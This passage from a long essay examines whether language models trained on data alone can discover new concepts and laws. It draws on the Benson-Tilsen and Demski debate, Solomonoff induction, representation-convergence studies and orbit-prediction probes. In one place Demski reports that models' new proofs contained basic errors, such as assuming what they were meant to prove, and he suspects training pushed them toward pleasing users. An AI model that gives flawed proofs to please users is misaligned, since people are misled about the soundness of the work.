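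There is also little reason to think that new axioms usually come from imagined sensations. According to *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), new rules in mathematics have arisen when people formalised an existing practice, borrowed an analogy, responded to the constraints of a problem or found structure hidden in a distant field. A model might be very bad at one of these and good at another.

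The claim that Einstein had no error signal also needs qualifying. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) counts Mercury's orbit among Einstein's starting points. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein knew by the summer of 1915 that his 1913 draft theory failed to explain the orbit, and that November he announced that his revised equations predicted it. The anomaly helped Einstein judge between versions of his theory, even if it did not inspire the theory.

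Physicists had also verified that inertial and gravitational mass are equal to within one part in a billion. Newton's theory assumes this equality, so it makes no wrong predictions about falling bodies. But such an exact coincidence is a clue for a learner that examines its theory's assumptions as well as its errors. Zahavy considers a related reply, that Einstein was simplifying the theory rather than the data, and answers that the simplicity was visible only in hindsight, because the search led through a lot of uglier mathematics. This is a problem for a program that accepts only steps that bring an immediate improvement, but less of a problem for a system that can try many ugly drafts before judging any of them.

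Balani and Panda present the physicist Max Planck as someone who jumped to a new concept without any bodily intuition. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units proportional to the frequency, E = hν. Historians generally say that he introduced these units to derive a formula he had found that October, which already fitted the latest measurements. Balani and Panda say instead that he was reacting to a prediction of classical physics that a hot object should radiate infinite energy. The historians' account is a better example for the sceptics than Einstein's story. Planck's formula fitted the measurements very well before he had the concept, so reducing its prediction error further could hardly have led him to the concept.

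*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) divides the jump into four steps and tests whether models can take the second, which is to abandon a natural explanation that turns out to be impossible and find one that works. Its puzzles show a model part of a mathematical structure and ask for the rest. In the simplest puzzle, one link runs from a single point into a hidden set, and another runs from the hidden set to a single point. The natural guess is that the hidden set contains one point. But the set must also have an operation that moves some of its points, undoes itself when repeated, and leaves the point where the incoming link arrives in place. The set can have at most three points. The only solution is a set of three in which one point stays put and the other two swap places, so a solver has to invent two points that nothing in the data suggested.

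Shi and colleagues tried 14 models on 259 puzzles of this general type. Without the constraints, three commercial models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials. With the constraints, they gave the correct answer in 159 of 162. Across all the models and runs, the natural answer appeared only once in 13,300 attempts where the constraints excluded it. Language models can therefore give explanations other than the obvious one. But Shi and colleagues supplied both the constraints and the form of the answer, as they acknowledge, whereas Einstein had to come up with the equivalence principle himself.

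In an earlier benchmark, summarised by Balani and Panda, models had to give the simplest hypothesis that would explain observations of an invented world. They did reasonably well when the world was simple and much worse as it became more complex. That looks more like a limited ability than a missing one, although Zahavy could reply that ordinary abduction is enough for the simple worlds. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) adds that the limit remains in dispute because laboratories have confirmed some predictions from hypotheses generated by Co-Scientist and similar systems.

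So the word "structurally" goes well beyond the evidence. Zahavy's point about training is stronger. If a learner already predicts the available observations almost perfectly, training on them does very little to move it towards a deeper theory, and it needs some other source of pressure to find one.

### Copied ideas and first-hand ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a broader argument, one that does not depend on bodies, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Abram Demski about how soon AI will match human intelligence in general. He distinguishes between ideas that a learner comes up with itself, which he calls "originary", and ideas it has copied. For example, a child learns to think of chairs largely unaided and then attaches the word "chair" to the idea. Someone who independently reinvents the wheel also has an originary idea, even though it is not new to the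 world. Benson-Tilsen thinks language models get their concepts mainly from text whose writers already had them.

On this view, a model's concepts are partial and fixed. The model can combine them in new ways within some range, but it does not rework them to suit a new context as people do. More training adds more partial concepts, but this takes a lot of data, and most of the added concepts were already in the data. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would hold even if a model never stopped training, as long as the training worked in much the same way as it does now.

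Benson-Tilsen argues that a model trained on the whole history of science might not pick up how scientists make discoveries, because scientists hardly ever write this down. Mathematicians publish a tidy proof and leave out the false starts and the half-formed ideas they dropped within seconds. A few, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, wrote about how mathematicians think, but even they could describe only a little of it. The process of discovery is a latent variable behind the published text, so this part of the argument is about the data as much as the learner.

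Demski doubts that the missing ability is so alien to language models. They can already write out long chains of reasoning, and developers can reward the chains that lead to correct answers. Demski expects that to keep improving at proofs, a model will eventually have to invent new abstractions as it reasons. If so, it could develop habits of discovery through practice, even though few people have described their own habits.

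When they debated, both agreed that models did badly on new problems. Demski had found that a model could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, like a good textbook but made basic mistakes when questions departed from the textbook. That evidence is out of date, because AI now solves problems that leading mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, as Leslie (2026) remarks in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*. But solving a problem is different from making a concept, and Benson-Tilsen would want to see AI produce concepts as good as those of human scientists and about as often.

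Demski and Benson-Tilsen also disagree about what would count as a first-hand concept. Demski mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a language model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen replies that the model merely attached a new name to ideas it already had. To Demski this sounds like a "god of the gaps" argument, in which creativity is always whatever machines have not done yet. Leslie similarly criticises sceptics who change their definition of reasoning whenever AI meets it, but also criticises enthusiasts who answer every shortcoming with "not yet", which no evidence could refute.

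Other critics of Benson-Tilsen deny that making concepts takes a special ability. They say creativity is mostly combining existing concepts, and that brilliant people have better building blocks and search the combinations more efficiently. The reproduction number fits this description, since demographers were already using such a number to measure how fast populations replace themselves, and epidemiologists applied the idea to infections.

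A person who knows 1,000 concepts can choose five of them in about eight trillion ways, and almost none of these combinations are useful. If creativity is recombination, most of the skill must lie in telling which combinations deserve attention. Benson-Tilsen could accept this and say that models lack that skill. The critics partly agree, since they too suspect that models search less well than people, but they think more training could reduce this weakness.

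Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) take a middle position in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. They hold that a language model extrapolates from what it learned in training, guided by the context, so it can do more than copy. If they are right, it should become less reliable the further a problem is from its training data, with no sharp boundary between old ideas and new ones.

### How much data a learner needs

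Benson-Tilsen also points to poor sample efficiency, meaning that language models need far more examples than people do to learn the same thing. Having a concept should reduce the number of examples a learner needs. For instance, someone who understands reproduction numbers can estimate R for a new disease from a few early case counts. A learner that needs data from thousands of epidemics to do the same may be memorising separate examples that one concept would cover.

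Demski replies mainly by citing the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a person encounters while growing up. By changing the design somewhat and training repeatedly on the same text, entrants built models that roughly matched GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen objects that modern models do much better. Demski answers that the entrants had small budgets, and that if the design of these networks kept them from forming human-like concepts, they should not have reached even GPT-2's command of language with so little text. That is a fair point against the claim that language models always need huge amounts of text. It is weaker evidence about deep concepts, because GPT-2 could write fluent sentences while understanding little about the world.

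Demski adds that larger models generally learn more from each example, so the gap might close as models grow. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has since examined both this reply and the gap itself in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens (pieces of words) before adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The ratio is at least 50,000 and may be close to a million.

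To see what size can do, Patel uses the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to the results of many training runs:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain for any model, and the other letters are constants. The computing cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed cost, the error is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so at that point the term for the model's size is β/α times the term for the data. An infinitely large model would make the size term vanish. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the error returned to its old level, which means that the model could manage with less data by a factor of

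(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The researchers estimated α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which gives about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10. Either figure accounts for little of a gap of 50,000, and Patel concludes that people must be on a different curve.

If the formula holds this far outside the range where the researchers tested it, size alone will not close the gap. This does not refute the BabyLM reply, because the formula describes one training method and the BabyLM entrants changed the method. A new method could have different constants or follow a different formula.

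Patel also considers the objection that the comparison is unfair to machines because evolution may have done most of our training. The human genome contains at most about three gigabytes of information, while the largest models take up terabytes, so the genome has no room for a comparable set of learned weights. But it could contain a very good learning method, which Patel thinks is probably what evolution found. In the terms used earlier, people may be born with a much better inductive bias.

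Another objection is that children also see, hear and touch things. Counting this sensory data might raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would remove much of the gap. Patel replies that blind people and deaf people are just as intelligent as everyone else, so the extra data cannot be what makes people intelligent. But this shows only that no particular sense is indispensable. A blind child still handles objects and a deaf child still watches them, and either touch or sight may give a child most of what it needs.

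Models remain inefficient learners after their basic training, which is harder for optimists to explain. An educated person can pick up a new programming language without a large team of teachers. According to Patel, developers teach a model a new professional skill by paying hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes, and the model may then attempt a single problem hundreds or thousands of times. If the model had already formed the right general concepts, one would expect it to need much less help with each new skill.

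Still, inefficient learning is only indirect evidence about concepts, because a learner might need a million examples to form a concept and then use it as well as anyone. The inefficiency may not matter commercially either, since, as Patel notes, a company trains a model once and can spread the cost over billions of conversations. It matters more for subjects like financial crises, where developers cannot commission more examples as they can with spreadsheets.

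### Whether theory comes before data

Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI predicts from past data, whereas people can hold a theory that the data do not yet support and then produce the data. They call this mismatch a "data–belief asymmetry", and their example is heavier-than-air flight.

The history of flight fits Felin and Holweg's argument well. In the 1890s Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist of the time, had no faith in any form of flight except ballooning. In December 1903 Samuel Langley's well-funded flying machine fell into the Potomac, and nine days later the Wright brothers flew. Anyone forecasting from the record of earlier attempts would have bet against them. The brothers believed that flight was possible and that the main unsolved problem was control, so they knew what to try. When their early gliders produced less lift than they had calculated from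 published tables, they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of many small wings, so their theory had led them to collect data that nobody had. Felin and Holweg conclude that AI, which relies on past data, lacks this capacity for real novelty.

But the Wrights had evidence for their belief. Powered aircraft had a discouraging record, but birds fly despite being heavier than air, and Otto Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glider flights before a crash killed him in 1896. A belief that seems to lack data may therefore come from other data, which a broadly trained model could also have. Farmer's reply to Zahavy applies here too. Language models train on the writings of people who held theories, so their data include those theories and the reasons people gave for them. A model can also use a theory to suggest an experiment, even if somebody else has to carry it out.

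Felin and Holweg's example is also one in which the belief turned out to be right. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines held their beliefs against the data just as firmly, and they were wrong. Zahavy similarly suggests that an inventive AI may need strong beliefs about how the world should be, such as Kepler's faith that the Sun belonged at the centre. But Kepler was equally convinced that the five regular solids, nested inside one another, explained the spacing of the planets, and they do not. He found that Mars moves in an ellipse through years of work on Tycho Brahe's observations, during which he rejected one attractive orbit because it missed the data by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon.

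## The case that enough varied data is sufficient

Optimists can also cite Kepler's eight minutes of arc as evidence. They expect that correcting such small errors across far more varied data will push a learner towards the real variables of a domain. Their argument begins with a mathematical link between prediction and compression.

### Why prediction rewards general laws

Suppose two computers run the same language model, and one has to send the other a text. Both can calculate the probability p that the model gives to each possible next word. A standard coding method then uses about log₂(1/p) bits for the word that actually comes, so a word with p = 1/2 takes one bit and a word with p = 1/1,024 takes ten. Apart from the choice of unit, the total is the model's training error. Reducing the error therefore shortens the message, so training a language model amounts to looking for a shorter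 description of the text.

A full description must also include the model itself, which is why optimists stress variety. Suppose each domain's rule of thumb takes 400 bits, while a general law that fits equally well takes 1,000 bits, plus 50 for each domain to specify how it applies there. For two domains the rules of thumb are shorter, at 800 bits against 1,100. For three domains the law is shorter, at 1,150 against 1,200, and for a hundred it takes 6,000 bits against 40,000. A learner with only planetary data may do well enough with ellipses, but one that must also cover tides and falling apples has a reason to prefer the law of gravity.

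However, ordinary training does not count the bits in the weights. A network with a trillion weights has room for many rules of thumb, and it will learn the general law instead only if its training has some bias towards simplicity. Training may also be slow to pick up a concept that matters mainly in unusual situations, such as financial crises, because rare regularities have little effect on the error. A regularity that saves one bit once in a million words lowers the average error by a millionth of a bit per word, so training may pick up thousands of more common regularities first.

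### An ideal learner that nobody can build

In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a learner that favors hypotheses with shorter programs. His method, Solomonoff induction, starts with every hypothesis that a computer program could express. If the shortest program for a hypothesis has ℓ bits, the hypothesis gets a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to what happened. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions.

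This learner comes with a guarantee. Suppose the true hypothesis μ is somewhere on the list and its program has K bits. Let M(x) be the probability that the weighted average gives to a whole record x. Since μ is part of the average,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) · μ(x)

Taking logarithms shows that a message coded with M is at most K bits longer than one coded with the truth, however long the record grows. For a record made of zeros and ones, a further step limits the expected total of the squared errors in the learner's probabilities:

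Σ (M's probability − true probability)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K ≈ 0.35 K

If the shortest program that describes how the data arise is 1,000 bits long, the learner's expected squared errors add up to at most about 347. Its probabilities can then be off by more than 0.1 in only about 35,000 predictions on average, however many it makes. The learner needs no knowledge of the domain, as long as such a program exists.

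The ideal learner is also a partial answer to Zahavy. It never has to invent a hypothesis, because every computable hypothesis is on its list from the start. Abduction is then a search through that list, and the sceptic's objection becomes that the search is too long.

The calculation cannot be completed. To calculate the weights, the learner must find out what every program produces, and some programs run for a very long time without any output. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. Running the programs for longer improves the approximation, but nobody can calculate how close it is. A time limit on each program would make the calculation possible but not practical. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to test them all.

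Real networks adjust one set of weights in small steps, so the guarantee for Solomonoff's ideal learner does not apply to them. Even for the ideal learner, the guarantee covers only predictions of the next entries in the same record. That learner could forecast the shop's sales as well as anyone and still be unable to separate the effect of price cuts from that of advertising. The shortest description of the record contains the real variables only if leaving them out would make the description longer.

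### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about the dangers of AI, uses Solomonoff's ideal to argue that people extract very little from their data. In his story *That Alien Message*, one person in a thousand is as able as Einstein. One day the stars start to brighten or dim, one each second, and after about six weeks astronomers have a grid of 4,194,304 bits. Neighbouring parts of the grid resemble each other, as they do in a picture, and some physicists suggest that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space. The physicists guard against theories that merely fit the data by showing new students only the first 32 rows and testing whether the students' models predict the other 224.

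Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits small motions in the five-dimensional space and contradicts the main rival theory. The third grid requires a major correction to the proposed laws of motion. From the fifth onwards, the grids look almost exactly as expected.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein was nowhere near using evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. In theory, one bit can rule out up to half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so 20 bits could single out one hypothesis among a million. A single webcam frame contains millions of bits.

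But most of those bits describe the apple's skin and the lighting. For an apple near the ground, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion, far too little to show up in a webcam's pixels. The frames therefore cannot favour relativity over Newton's theory, and only relativity's simplicity could. Solomonoff's learner considers every computable theory before the first frame, so considering relativity is also a modest achievement for it.

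*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a reply by a pseudonymous computer scientist, accepts for the sake of argument that three frames contain enough information. It objects that extracting the information takes many steps, each building on earlier ones. Cryptography depends on this difference between having information and being able to use it. An encrypted message and the public key used to encrypt it may together determine the original text, yet nobody can work the text out in a reasonable time.

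A clever learner might skip some steps, but only if it already has the knowledge to do so, from evolution, earlier training or its designers. According to the reply, a superintelligence that knows nothing about the world is mathematically impossible, because intelligence is mostly a stock of reusable abstractions. The reply doesn't estimate how many steps it takes to discover gravity, and it describes its own comparison with famous hard computing problems as loose.

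This objection weakens the webcam claim but supports the argument from varied data. If abstractions carry over between fields, a broadly trained learner will already know geometry and calculus when it sees the apple. According to the reply, GPT-2, a model trained on text, can identify images reasonably well with few changes. Yudkowsky's physicists have a similar advantage, since they start with all of Earth's mathematics. The story therefore shows how much a learner that already has many concepts might gain from a small amount of data, but not where the first concepts come from.

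### Whether different networks converge

If the real variables give the shortest description, networks with different designs and data should develop similar internal representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. Their hypothesis is that networks trained on photographs or captions are converging on one statistical model of the reality behind both. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which here correspond to the photographs and captions.

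Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Every additional task rules out some representations, larger networks have a better chance of containing the best one, and networks tend more strongly towards simple solutions as they grow.

To measure the similarity, they used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A network turns each input into a list of numbers. The lists from two networks are not directly comparable, but researchers can compare which inputs each network places close together. For each picture i, they found the k = 10 nearest pictures in a vision network, N_A(i), and the ten captions nearest to its caption in a language model, N_B(i). The score is the average share of these neighbours that match:

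score = (1/n) × Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If three of the ten match, that picture scores 0.3, while chance gives about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

They also prove that convergence occurs in an idealised world. Learners there practise telling observations that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. The similarity they learn between two observations a and b is, up to a constant,

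log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

which compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If thunder and lightning each occur in 1 per cent of minutes and both occur in 0.5 per cent, the ratio is 0.005/0.0001 = 50. If each event has exactly one picture and one caption, these ratios are the same for pictures and for captions, so both learners arrive at the same similarities. Something like this happens with colours. Arranging them by how they occur together in photographs gives roughly the same layout as arranging colour words by their use in text, and both resemble human perception.

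The proof assumes away much of what makes a domain messy, because it requires each observation to identify the event completely, with no hidden variables. The learners also come to share only a record of what occurs together, which belongs to the level Pearl calls "seeing" and does not show what causes what.

Later tests have also weakened the experimental evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some popular measures favour large networks. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities between inputs at once. Wide networks get higher CKA scores even for unrelated data, and deep networks have more layers to compare, so they are more likely to match by chance. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the pictures and captions to measure how high the scores went by chance. The correlation between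 CKA and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for a measure based on shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even this agreement between vision and language models is very deep. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest make up about 1 per cent of the collection, so a poor match may count as a neighbour because there is nothing closer. When the collection grew to 15 million, the overlap between the two models' neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It fell much less for pairs of vision networks or pairs of language models. Given a photograph of a car, a vision network might pick out cars in the same pose, while a language model picks out captions about the same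 make. Vision and language models continued to agree when the number of neighbours counted grew with the collection, which suggests that they share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trace much of this disagreement to tests that demand different degrees of similarity. A larger collection makes the ten-neighbour test stricter, which explains at least part of the collapse. They also found that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can alone remove a trend when researchers report only the best-matching layers. For one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When the layers were held fixed, the trend kept its direction, so whether the overall arrangement converges remains open.

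Similarity can also arise without any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random, untrained weights scored 0.864 on CKA, a measure of how similar models' internal representations are, while trained models scored 0.612. The trained models agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Models often share a design and much of their training text, so their agreement may not be independent.

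*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) is better evidence for the optimists. It compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take sequences of symbols as input, and others take three-dimensional coordinates. Models that performed better had more similar representations, and shared training text can explain little of this.

Optimists could add that concepts are coarse by nature, since two people can share the concept of a car without agreeing on which two cars are most alike. But "car" is an easy concept that people have already named. It is harder to say when learners will arrive at the same summary of a domain without help.

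### Summaries that any learner would share

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, gives a more exact account of when this should happen. A gas in a box has an enormous number of molecules, but for most purposes someone outside needs only a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, because the other details have no noticeable effect at a distance. According to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, much of the world can be summarized this way, and many kinds of learner, including people, will learn the same summaries.

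Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have worked out when two learners' summaries must match. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system, such as opposite corners of the box, and let S be a summary, such as the temperature. S must meet two conditions:

- Mediation: to someone who knows S, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out S, and so is X₂ alone.

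Suppose one learner uses a summary S and another uses T, both summaries meet both conditions, and the learners agree on the probabilities of the data. Once the value of T is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation. By redundancy, each of them still determines S, so the value of S computed from X₁ must always match the value computed from X₂. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent, this is possible only if S has just one possible value left. T therefore determines S, and the same argument with S and T swapped shows that S determines T, so the two learners have the same concept under different names. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions for conditions that hold only approximately.

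This is an identifiability result, and like the repairs described earlier, it holds only if the world meets certain conditions. The example of the family on holiday shows how easily those conditions fail. Either the electricity meter or the water meter alone is enough to tell that nobody is home. But when the family is home, cooking and washing use both electricity and water, so the two meters remain correlated and "home or away" fails the mediation condition. Adding "cooking" as a second variable might account for the correlation, but neither meter alone reliably shows that someone is cooking, so redundancy fails. A cell probably contains a few variables that meet both conditions, as temperature does, and a great many that, like cooking, do not.

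A shared summary may also be the wrong one for the purpose. In the shop's ledger, "size of the promotion" meets both conditions, because it can be inferred from either column and nothing else links the two. Every learner could converge on this concept, and it still would not help a manager decide whether to cancel the advertising.

### What human text adds

Text offers a way out of this difficulty because its writers have already separated the variables. The terms "price cut" and "advertising" appear in many sentences about other shops, and some of those sentences report what happened when a manager stopped doing one of the two. The family's messages mention the holiday, which the meter does not record. Words can therefore serve as the labels that the theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues requires. Text can also express things that raw measurements hardly could. Huh and colleagues give the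 example of belief in freedom of speech, which would be very hard to show in a photograph.

This is probably the best explanation of why language models handle so many concepts from economics and biology. It is also consistent with the sceptics' theorems, which concern records that lack such labels and experiments. Text still counts as "data alone", but the claim that data alone is sufficient is now weaker, because people needed centuries of observation and experiment to work out the divisions that the model receives.

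Demski argued that it would be an odd coincidence for AI progress to stop right around the human level. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence if the data came from humans, and Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it. In Demski's account, a model that imitates text can at best reach the level of what people can write in large amounts. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. Automatic checking, which goes beyond data alone, raises it further because it can reward answers that no person could have produced or judged.

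Where people have no concept yet, their words may even mislead a learning system. Doctors long considered dropsy, a swelling caused by fluid, a disease in its own right. In 1827 the English physician Richard Bright linked many cases to damaged kidneys, and others come from a failing heart or liver. A model trained on earlier medical books would have learned a single variable for these separate conditions.

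But some doctors had already noted in their books that the urine of certain dropsy patients curdled when heated, a sign of the kidney disease that Bright identified. A learner looking for a short description of many such cases might have grouped the patients correctly before anyone had named the groups. Text can therefore help a learner find a concept that the writers lacked, if they recorded the relevant details without understanding them. If they saw no reason to record those details, the text has the same gap as any other record.

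### Everything that follows from what people know

Demski uses the idea of deductive closure to argue that a model could go beyond human knowledge. The deductive closure of what people know is everything that follows from some combination of it. No person has read more than a tiny part of the literature, so many consequences of published facts must have gone unnoticed. A model that has absorbed most of the literature could combine facts step by step and use each conclusion in further reasoning.

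The information scientist Don Swanson showed in 1986 that even in medicine, published findings can have consequences that no one has noticed. One set of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and another that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Swanson therefore suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later reported a benefit for some patients. The idea was new, but Swanson used only existing concepts, and it took a trial to find out whether the treatment worked.

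Demski goes further and proposes an "inductive closure", based on the experiment with the unnamed function. A model would add every general rule that the known facts support, deduce the consequences, look for more rules in the enlarged set, and repeat. If this process worked without limit, it would produce much of what people call theory.

In mathematics, closure does not strictly require new concepts, because a definition is an abbreviation and any proof that uses it could spell it out in full. In practice, this soon becomes impossible. If each of 30 definitions mentions the previous one twice, spelling out the last takes about a billion copies of the first (2³⁰). A system that explores far into the closure will therefore need its own definitions. This supports Demski's expectation that training on proofs will eventually force models to invent abstractions, but he cannot argue that they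 will be able to do so by assuming that they can explore far into the closure.

Outside mathematics, the recorded facts limit how far closure can go, because every round of induction and deduction starts from those same facts. Closure is most promising where researchers have already done the necessary experiments but haven't put the results together. That may cover much of biology, where researchers publish far more than anyone can read. It probably covers less of economics, where governments seldom run experiments on whole economies.

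Demski also doubted whether language models would reach even the deductive closure. When he asked for proofs of new theorems, they usually contained a basic error, often assuming what they were meant to prove. Newer models still made such errors, but they were harder to spot. He suspected that training had pushed the models too far toward giving users what they asked for. Like his category-theory example, this evidence is now out of date.

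### Concepts that are not ours

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) questions whether the real variables and human concepts are roughly the same, as the argument so far has assumed. A network that tells sweaters from shoes could use their shape, as people do. It could also use a fine texture that predicts sweaters reliably but that people ignore, or a background colour that happens to appear with sweaters in one collection of pictures.

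Networks seem to learn a mixture of these. Developers often reuse a network trained for one task in another, which would not work if the network had learned only accidental patterns in its first dataset. But adding noise too faint for people to notice can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon, so it must rely partly on features that people do not use. Freiesleben suspects that, for prediction alone, useful non-human concepts far outnumber human ones.

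Freiesleben proposes two tests for whether part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when the concept applies, and removing or changing it must alter the concept's role in the network's predictions. Many well-known findings meet at most the first test. In one study, researchers counted a unit in an image network as representing a concept if the area it responded to overlapped with the labelled area by as little as 4 per cent. When they later removed such units, the network's performance on the relevant category dropped by only about 8 per cent on average. Freiesleben concludes that if networks hold human concepts, they probably spread them over many units.

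The optimists need only claim that networks find variables that work, so non-human concepts do not refute them. But these concepts do show that a network can predict well without adopting ours. Wentworth's redundancy condition may partly explain why the concepts differ. Even with the added noise, the panda's outline can be read from many parts of the picture, while the texture that misled the network evidently cannot. Learners may therefore agree on the sturdier features and differ on the fragile ones.

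Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, prefers to say that networks learn functional concept proxies rather than concepts. A functional concept proxy is something in a network that plays the same causal role as a concept in some tasks but not in others. For example, researchers found units associated with trees that played this role in one network's task of generating pictures. As they switched off more of these units, more trees disappeared from the pictures.

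Boge argues that such units are only stand-ins, pointing out that the same kind of network sometimes put greyish-violet smudges into its pictures of bedrooms. Nobody who understands beds would connect them with smudges, so he infers that the network had learned correlations between pixels without any meaning. This does not quite follow, because the researchers improved the pictures by switching off the units that caused the smudges, which suggests that the network's ability to draw bedrooms did not depend on those units.

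Boge also argues that people keep enriching a concept by connecting it to new ones. A student may begin a course on epigenetics knowing only that the word sounds like "genetics", and finish it able to connect epigenetics to prions and diabetes. A network trained to reduce a single measure of error has little opportunity to do this, although Boge expects the case that such systems have real concepts to grow stronger as they learn from several kinds of input.

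Stand-ins could still be very successful. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from the questioner. Boge worries about the opposite case, an "Actually Smart Hans", in which a network succeeds because it has found a real feature that people have no concept for. In particle physics, networks given basic measurements seem to work out more informative quantities that physicists normally calculate from those measurements. Physicists could recognise these quantities because they had already defined them.

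If a network found an equally useful quantity that nobody had defined, data alone would have taught the network something people still could not understand. People would also have trouble knowing when to trust it, because a stand-in, by Boge's definition, fails outside some set of tasks, and people who cannot interpret it cannot tell in advance where that set ends.

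## Whether accurate prediction forces a model to find the underlying law

Planetary orbits are the cleanest test because physicists know the law that governs them and a computer can simulate as many as needed. Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They recorded positions every week for half of the systems and every six months for the rest, then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict each next position.

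The model predicted very accurately on solar systems outside its training data, with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of variation that the predictions explain, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Even 100 steps ahead, the model's average squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes the planet doesn't move.

That is roughly as far as Kepler got. Vafa and colleagues used their inductive bias probe to test whether the model had also learned Newton's laws.

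### Testing for Newton with a hundred examples

A physicist who knows how a system works needs only a few examples to learn a new quantity that depends on it. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future depends entirely on the system's state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The experimenters therefore make up a quantity that depends only on the state, such as twice the planet's eastward distance from the star minus its northward speed, and calculate it for 100 examples. They fine-tune a copy of the orbit model by training it briefly on these examples, then record its predictions for other orbits. They repeat this with a fresh copy and a new made-up quantity each time, until they have 100 copies.

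Many quantities fit the same 100 examples, so the experimenters cannot mark any single prediction as wrong. Instead, they look for a pattern across the copies. If two planets are in almost the same state, each copy should predict almost the same value for both, whatever quantity it learned. If the states are very different, the values should usually differ too. For comparison, the experimenters run the same test on a simple learner that is given the true state. The orbit model did badly, as its copies often gave similar values to very different states and different values to very similar ones.

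Vafa and colleagues also tested the model on gravity itself. Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the model on true forces from thousands of solar systems. They then passed its predictions to a symbolic regression program, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. For one sample of solar systems the program returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and for another F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Five samples gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense. When a simple learner estimated the forces from the true states, the same program found Newton's law in all five samples.

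The force test is a little unfair. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet's mass hardly affects its own path, so it is almost impossible to infer from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including the true force at two moments from every test system in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance still varied within a system. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. That model's formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong, although the force does at least decrease with distance.

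### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the evidence

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning changes the model it is supposed to measure. Fine-tuning usually begins by attaching a new output layer with random weights. The large early errors from this layer can distort the rest of the network before fine-tuning makes use of what the network has already learned.

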